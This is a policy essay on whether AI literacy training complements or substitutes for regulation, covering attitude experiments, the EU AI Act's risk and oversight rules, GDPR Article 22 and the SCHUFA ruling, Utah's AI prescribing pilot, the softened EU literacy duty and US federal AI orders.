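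Practical experience with AI may affect people's views on its use less than information does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 American workers online to classify experts' comments. Some comments made positive predictions about AI, some made negative ones and others were about fashion. Either a human manager or an algorithm assigned each worker's task. Working for an algorithm changed how people did the job, but not whether they wanted governments to use algorithms in decisions such as parole. Reading the comments about AI did change their views, even when the comments contradicted what they had believed, and the change was still there days later.

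The result suggests that a course built around using a chatbot would affect political views less than one that explained how AI has helped or harmed people. But a single encounter with an automated manager is a weak test of how experience affects those views. The workers also answered questions about whether governments should use AI, and someone might support its use in parole decisions while wanting it tightly regulated.

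Battiston and colleagues tested attitudes to regulation more directly by showing workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. They report that the videos affected support for AI regulation and for a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Workers learned something about AI's abilities from the videos, but not how to protect themselves from its mistakes.

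No published experiment seems to have assigned people to a course in AI discernment and then measured their support for regulation, but some studies include parts of that design. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked to a language model set up to change their views, and a randomly chosen group first saw a warning about this. The researchers measured people's beliefs and their trust in AI before and after the conversation. Adding a few questions about regulation to an experiment like this would test whether the warning weakens support for rules, though reading a warning teaches people much less than taking a course.

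*Translating AI literacy into public participation in AI policy*, a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults, examines whether AI literacy leads people to take part in policymaking. Those who take part might argue for weaker rules as well as stronger ones. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered by another team in June 2026, randomly assigns people to videos and measures their support for AI-specific regulation, but it is mainly about jobs and the economy.

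To test this properly, researchers would randomly assign people to a discernment course or an equally long course on something else, and check that the first course improved discernment. Some weeks later, they would ask both groups whether they supported particular rules, stating the costs of each. The questions would need to cover several kinds of rule, because support tends to be stronger where AI affects public goods such as health care and education, as *Understanding support for AI regulation* notes. Each group would need about 1,400 people for the study to have a good chance of detecting a rise in support from 64 to 69 per cent.

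The same researchers could test whether offering a course reduces support for a rule. They would ask new participants to vote on a rule, either alone or alongside a national literacy programme, and tell half of those offered the programme how well such training has worked in trials. If displacement works as it did with the carbon tax, support for the rule should fall among people offered the programme, but recover among those told that training cut mistakes by only about a tenth in the San Diego hospital.

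### When companies pay for the lessons

Chater and Loewenstein think companies promote individual remedies to reduce pressure for regulation. They note that fossil fuel companies encouraged people to calculate their carbon footprints. From the early 1920s, the motor industry blamed road deaths on individuals, especially pedestrians, and called for better education of road users. Britain's gambling industry agreed to display the odds of winning on slot machines, but in a form that gamblers find hard to notice and understand.

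Sunstein called this a conspiracy theory. Chater and Loewenstein reply that it requires no conspiracy, since each company can see for itself that a campaign about personal responsibility costs less than a tax or a ban. Their reply is a good one, but showing that the campaigns worked is harder. Chater and Loewenstein chose their examples to illustrate an argument, and nobody knows how strictly governments would have regulated these industries without the campaigns.

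AI companies have the same incentive. A developer that persuades the public to blame careless users for AI errors may face weaker demands to prevent them. But it also has commercial reasons to pay for AI literacy lessons, because people who know how to use a product buy more of it and complain less. Paying for lessons is therefore weak evidence that a company wants to avoid regulation. A letter to legislators citing the company's courses as a reason to drop or delay a bill would be much stronger evidence.

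The content of the lessons would also indicate whether a sponsor wanted to shift responsibility to users. A course on AI errors can teach people to check a chatbot's answers, and it can also explain how the developer could have prevented the errors. A sponsor that wanted to shift responsibility would leave out the second part, much as the motor industry taught pedestrians to watch for cars without asking for safer ones.

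Companies don't always prefer education to rules; British banks want more rules for technology and telecoms firms. A company that sponsors lessons is more likely to present them as an alternative to a rule when the rule would cost it money. A government that wants both lessons and rules could fund the lessons through a levy on AI companies and let independent teachers write them. Whenever it announced lessons, it could also publish their measured results, which would give voters the kind of information that restored support for the carbon tax.

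## How have lawmakers combined the three safeguards?

Lawmakers often put technical controls, legal duties and training into the same law, and must then decide how the three relate. They can rank the safeguards, so that a company may rely on warnings only for dangers it can't remove through design. They can let one safeguard replace another, for example by lifting a restriction if a company adds a human reviewer. They can also make one depend on another, as when a law is workable only if companies have technical standards to follow and trained staff to supervise the AI system.

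### Design before warnings

The EU's AI Act ranks safeguards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff. Article 9 requires the company that develops a system, its *provider*, to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, the provider must add controls for risks that it can't eliminate. It must also give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system, called *deployers*.

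This list is only partly a strict ranking. The added controls are expressly for risks that design can't eliminate, but information and training are not ranked below the other measures just because they are listed last. A provider must supply the information even if its design is excellent. It must also consider how much knowledge and training to expect of the deployer, so a company that sells a scan-reading tool only to radiologists might be able to justify fewer built-in protections than one that sells it to the public.

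The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American product-liability law, similarly says that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule the same year in the case of a mechanic injured by an exploding tyre. He had been fitting it to a wheel of the wrong size, despite a label on the tyre warning against this. The court held the manufacturer liable because a safer design was available and the warning did not excuse its failure to use one. States make their own law on this, so the rule varies.

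Workplace safety has the most developed ranking of safeguards, known as the hierarchy of controls. An employer should remove a hazard if possible. If not, the employer should replace it with something safer or, failing that, separate workers from it with equipment such as a machine guard. Training and working procedures come next, and protective clothing last. A 1989 EU directive likewise requires employers to combat risks at source and to prefer measures that protect everyone over those that protect one worker at a time.

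The main reason for this order is that a machine guard protects even a tired or untrained worker, while a warning protects only someone who reads, remembers and follows it. The small gains from phishing lessons support this reasoning. The order also counters the provider's incentive to rely on warnings. The provider pays for a redesign, but training and checking take up the deployer's staff time. If a warning were always enough, the provider would usually choose it, even where a redesign would cost less overall.

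Putting design first can waste money, though. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 suitable applicants a year, and each loses £5,000. Training recruiters costs £200,000 a year and prevents a quarter of these errors. A £2 million redesign would prevent 30 per cent of the rest, sparing 225 people a total of £1.1 million a year. Over five years the redesign would prevent £5.6 million of losses, but if the provider replaces the tool after one year, it costs more than it saves. AI products change quickly, so the shorter life is quite realistic.

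On its own, "technically feasible" would seem to require the redesign in both cases, because the phrase doesn't mention cost. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, and it calls for an appropriate balance between measures, so a provider could argue that a very expensive redesign falls outside the duty. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* discusses the need for more guidance on keeping the Act's proportionate safeguards effective as technology changes. American law addresses cost more explicitly, since an injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

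Article 9 also requires providers to consider how their measures interact. So a provider that adds a filter should presumably account for the errors that users will stop catching because of it.

In 2026 the EU went further for one kind of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans the sale of systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans the sale of other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, so just telling users not to make them would hardly be enough. Better filters therefore raise the legal standard for every provider instead of making it unnecessary.

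### A human reviewer in exchange for a right

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent, but in both cases the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

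The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates a loophole. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, Article 22 applies. If the software recommends rejection and an employee approves the recommendation, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated. If this argument succeeds, a human safeguard replaces the legal one, and it may protect the applicant very little if the employee approves every recommendation. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 guidelines that require the reviewer to have real influence over the decision and the authority and competence to change it.

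The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to people with poor scores.

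The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, the credit agency could have refused to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it didn't know how the score worked. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 merely by passing the score to a human at another company who nearly always follows it.

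The judgment does not settle how strongly a lender can rely on a score before the rule applies. If staff follow 98 per cent of scores, they may be approving them blindly, or the scores may be very good. The lender could test this by having staff decide a random sample of applications without seeing the score. If their decisions often differ from those of colleagues who have seen it, the score is strongly influencing the outcome. A lender could avoid the rule by employing reviewers who weigh other evidence and depart from the score when it is wrong. That would be a fair exchange for the applicant, who would get a real human judgement.

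In November 2025 the Commission proposed another change to Article 22, which would let companies use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. That would give them less reason to employ a reviewer just for show, but it would also make full automation easier. The proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

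### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even where they remove no legal right. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green finds that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. They also shift blame from the agency and its supplier to the employee using the algorithm.

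In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, although the company kept its method secret. The court ruled that the score could not determine the sentence and that judges had to receive written warnings about its limits. Human judgment and a warning thus helped make a secret formula acceptable in sentencing.

Good evidence supports Green's first claim, but it varies with the task, and Sweden's breast-screening trial shows that people and AI can work well together. The claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is harder to establish because it depends on whether the agency would have gone ahead without the safeguard. The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's release of Astra.

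Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review and approve the plan. This would be slow and expensive for minor uses, but it seems reasonable for decisions about welfare payments or prison, where an error may be very hard to undo.

### Utah's fading supervision

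Utah is testing an arrangement in which evidence about an AI system gradually replaces some human supervision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the AI's decisions after it has made them. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

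The doctor can stop a harmful prescription for any of the first 100 patients. From patient 101 onwards, she can only find out about it afterwards and perhaps limit the damage. The early checks need to show that this change is safe, but 100 patients are too few to reliably reveal an uncommon error. If one prescription in 200 were harmful, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and an 8 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 500. If doctors noticed only half of the harmful prescriptions, those chances would rise to 78 and 29 per cent.

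This matters less because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so most errors should do limited harm. That technical limit makes it safer to reduce human checking, but the same schedule would be reckless for drugs that can kill at the wrong dose. It would also be better to base the loosening of supervision on the results of the reviews, since several serious errors among 500 patients would be a reason to tighten it.

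### Overseers need tools, and rules need standards

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems can't substitute human oversight for their other duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires oversight particularly to address risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Overseers are therefore supposed to catch what the other safeguards miss, which may be rare and difficult cases that people often overlook.

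Overseers can't do this without help from the system's design. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties are complements, close to the weakest-link case described earlier. Oversight does little good if the system gives the overseer no way to intervene, if she can't recognise a failure, or if she fears dismissal for pressing the stop button.

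Article 14 nevertheless lets providers leave some oversight work to deployers. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It may well prefer the deployer's measures, because the deployer pays for them.

For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks should make it harder for each person to leave the work to the other. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, and a false match by those authorities could deprive someone of their liberty.

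The legal duties depend on technical work. European standards bodies are writing standards that turn general requirements, such as adequate accuracy, into specifications that engineers can follow. A provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. The European Parliament and Council cite both delays as reasons for postponing the main high-risk rules. For systems used in areas such as employment and policing, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

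The postponement also affects the human safeguard. The duty to appoint competent overseers has the same two starting dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. An employer hardly needs a finished technical standard to train the person who supervises its hiring software, so lawmakers could have started that duty sooner. However, the training would have been less useful before providers had to design their systems for oversight.

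The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline in case these never arrived. Parliament preferred fixed dates, and the final law has them. Fixed dates seem wiser, because companies help to write technical standards, and under the Commission's plan some would have gained from writing them slowly.

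Another concession may outlast the delay. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules begin can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This encourages companies to release products before the deadline. It could also discourage major safety improvements, since making one might subject the product to all the rules.

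### The duty to teach staff about AI

Article 4 of the AI Act covers many more people than the overseers of high-risk systems. It originally required all providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff who worked with AI had a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. This duty began to apply in February 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq, making it one of the first parts of the Act to do so.

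| Stage | Who would be responsible? | What would they have to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Original duty, February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure sufficient literacy |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage companies to provide it |
| Parliament's position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers, with public support | Take steps to improve literacy |
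| Law in force, 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with public support | Take measures to support the development of literacy |

The Commission argued that a single duty could not suit every kind of company and that it burdened small firms in particular. It still called AI literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations". It estimated that the whole package of amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million, but it did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. Yet moving a duty from every company that uses AI to governments is a policy choice, and one alternative was to keep the duty for large firms only.

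Data protection authorities objected. In January, the EDPB, which brings together national regulators, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, recommended keeping the duty on companies (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They argued that any new public duty to promote literacy should "complement, not replace" it. Member states' governments sided with the Commission. A negotiating document from May, published by the Bavarian business association vbw, shows that they wanted to encourage companies rather than oblige them. They added that companies would still have to train staff where other parts of the Act required it.

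law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026) reports that two European Parliament committees voted on 18 March to keep the duty on companies, while clarifying that it did not guarantee any individual a particular level of literacy. The full chamber adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

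The compromise keeps a weaker version of the duty. Companies must help their staff develop AI literacy, taking account of what they already know and whom the AI will affect, but don't have to guarantee any result. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, advises that this means documenting training and awareness programmes without certifying that any individual is competent.

A duty to provide training is easier to meet than a duty to produce skill. The San Diego hospital could have documented thousands of phishing lessons that its staff barely looked at. But no employer can guarantee that everyone learns, and a strict duty might have led firms to buy certificates. A better duty might require larger companies to test whether staff catch planted errors and to improve the training if they don't. Nobody knows whether the original version worked, because national authorities were due to begin enforcing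 it only in August 2026, days after the softer version replaced it.

### Did lawmakers treat literacy as a substitute for rules?

EU lawmakers relaxed the literacy duty and postponed the high-risk rules in the same law. If they had considered the two to be substitutes, they might have demanded more training to make up for the delay. This counts against the simple view that governments offer education to avoid regulating.

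But it doesn't show that the two safeguards are complements either. Both changes came from a wish to reduce the burden on business. A government with that aim may cut two safeguards at once even if losing one makes the other more valuable. The votes show what politicians were willing to enact, but they are little evidence of how much harm either safeguard prevents.

The law also added the ban on AI-made intimate images, so it was not a general retreat. Parliament defended the literacy duty but accepted later dates for the high-risk rules. The outcome was a bargain between supporters of different safeguards.

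Lawmakers seem to have treated one safeguard as a substitute for another in their arguments, if not in the outcome. The Commission defended dropping the general literacy duty partly on the grounds that training duties for deployers of high-risk systems would remain, and the member states made a similar point. But the same package postponed those training duties until December 2027. Until then, a company that uses AI to choose staff has only the softened duty in Article 4. Lawmakers who justify removing one safeguard by pointing to another should at least make sure that the other is in force.

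### Education and state laws in the United States

The US federal government has promoted AI education while trying to limit state regulation of AI. In April 2025 President Trump's order *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* set up a White House task force and a national student competition, and directed agencies to support AI lessons in schools and training for teachers. In July the administration's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended making AI skills a priority in education and workforce funding. It also recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and give less to states whose rules they judged burdensome.

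Congress was less willing to stop the states. The House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. In December, Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also called for a federal law to override such rules, with exceptions that included child safety. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so the outcome depends largely on the courts and Congress.

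The two orders call for more education and fewer state rules, but they offer little evidence that one is meant to replace the other. The education order is mainly about preparing a workforce to use and develop AI. The December order justifies overriding state laws by the cost of complying with fifty different sets of rules and the need to compete with other countries. Neither order presents better education as a reason for people to need less protection.

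The lessons may be a weak safeguard, because pupils could learn to use a chatbot for homework or build an app without getting better at catching AI errors. The Labor Department's February 2026 AI literacy framework comes closer to teaching that skill because its topics include evaluating AI output, but publishing a framework doesn't show that anyone has learned to do it.

The EU weakened its AI literacy duty and postponed its rules, while the US government expanded education and opposed state rules. Both said they wanted to make it easier for companies to develop and use AI. Training workers serves that aim, but requiring employers to provide the training raises their costs, so the same aim could lead one government to promote AI literacy and the other to relax the duty to provide it. Neither the EU's amendments nor the two American orders include a case of a minister or legislator withdrawing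 a particular rule because a course had made it unnecessary, which would be clearer evidence of substitution.
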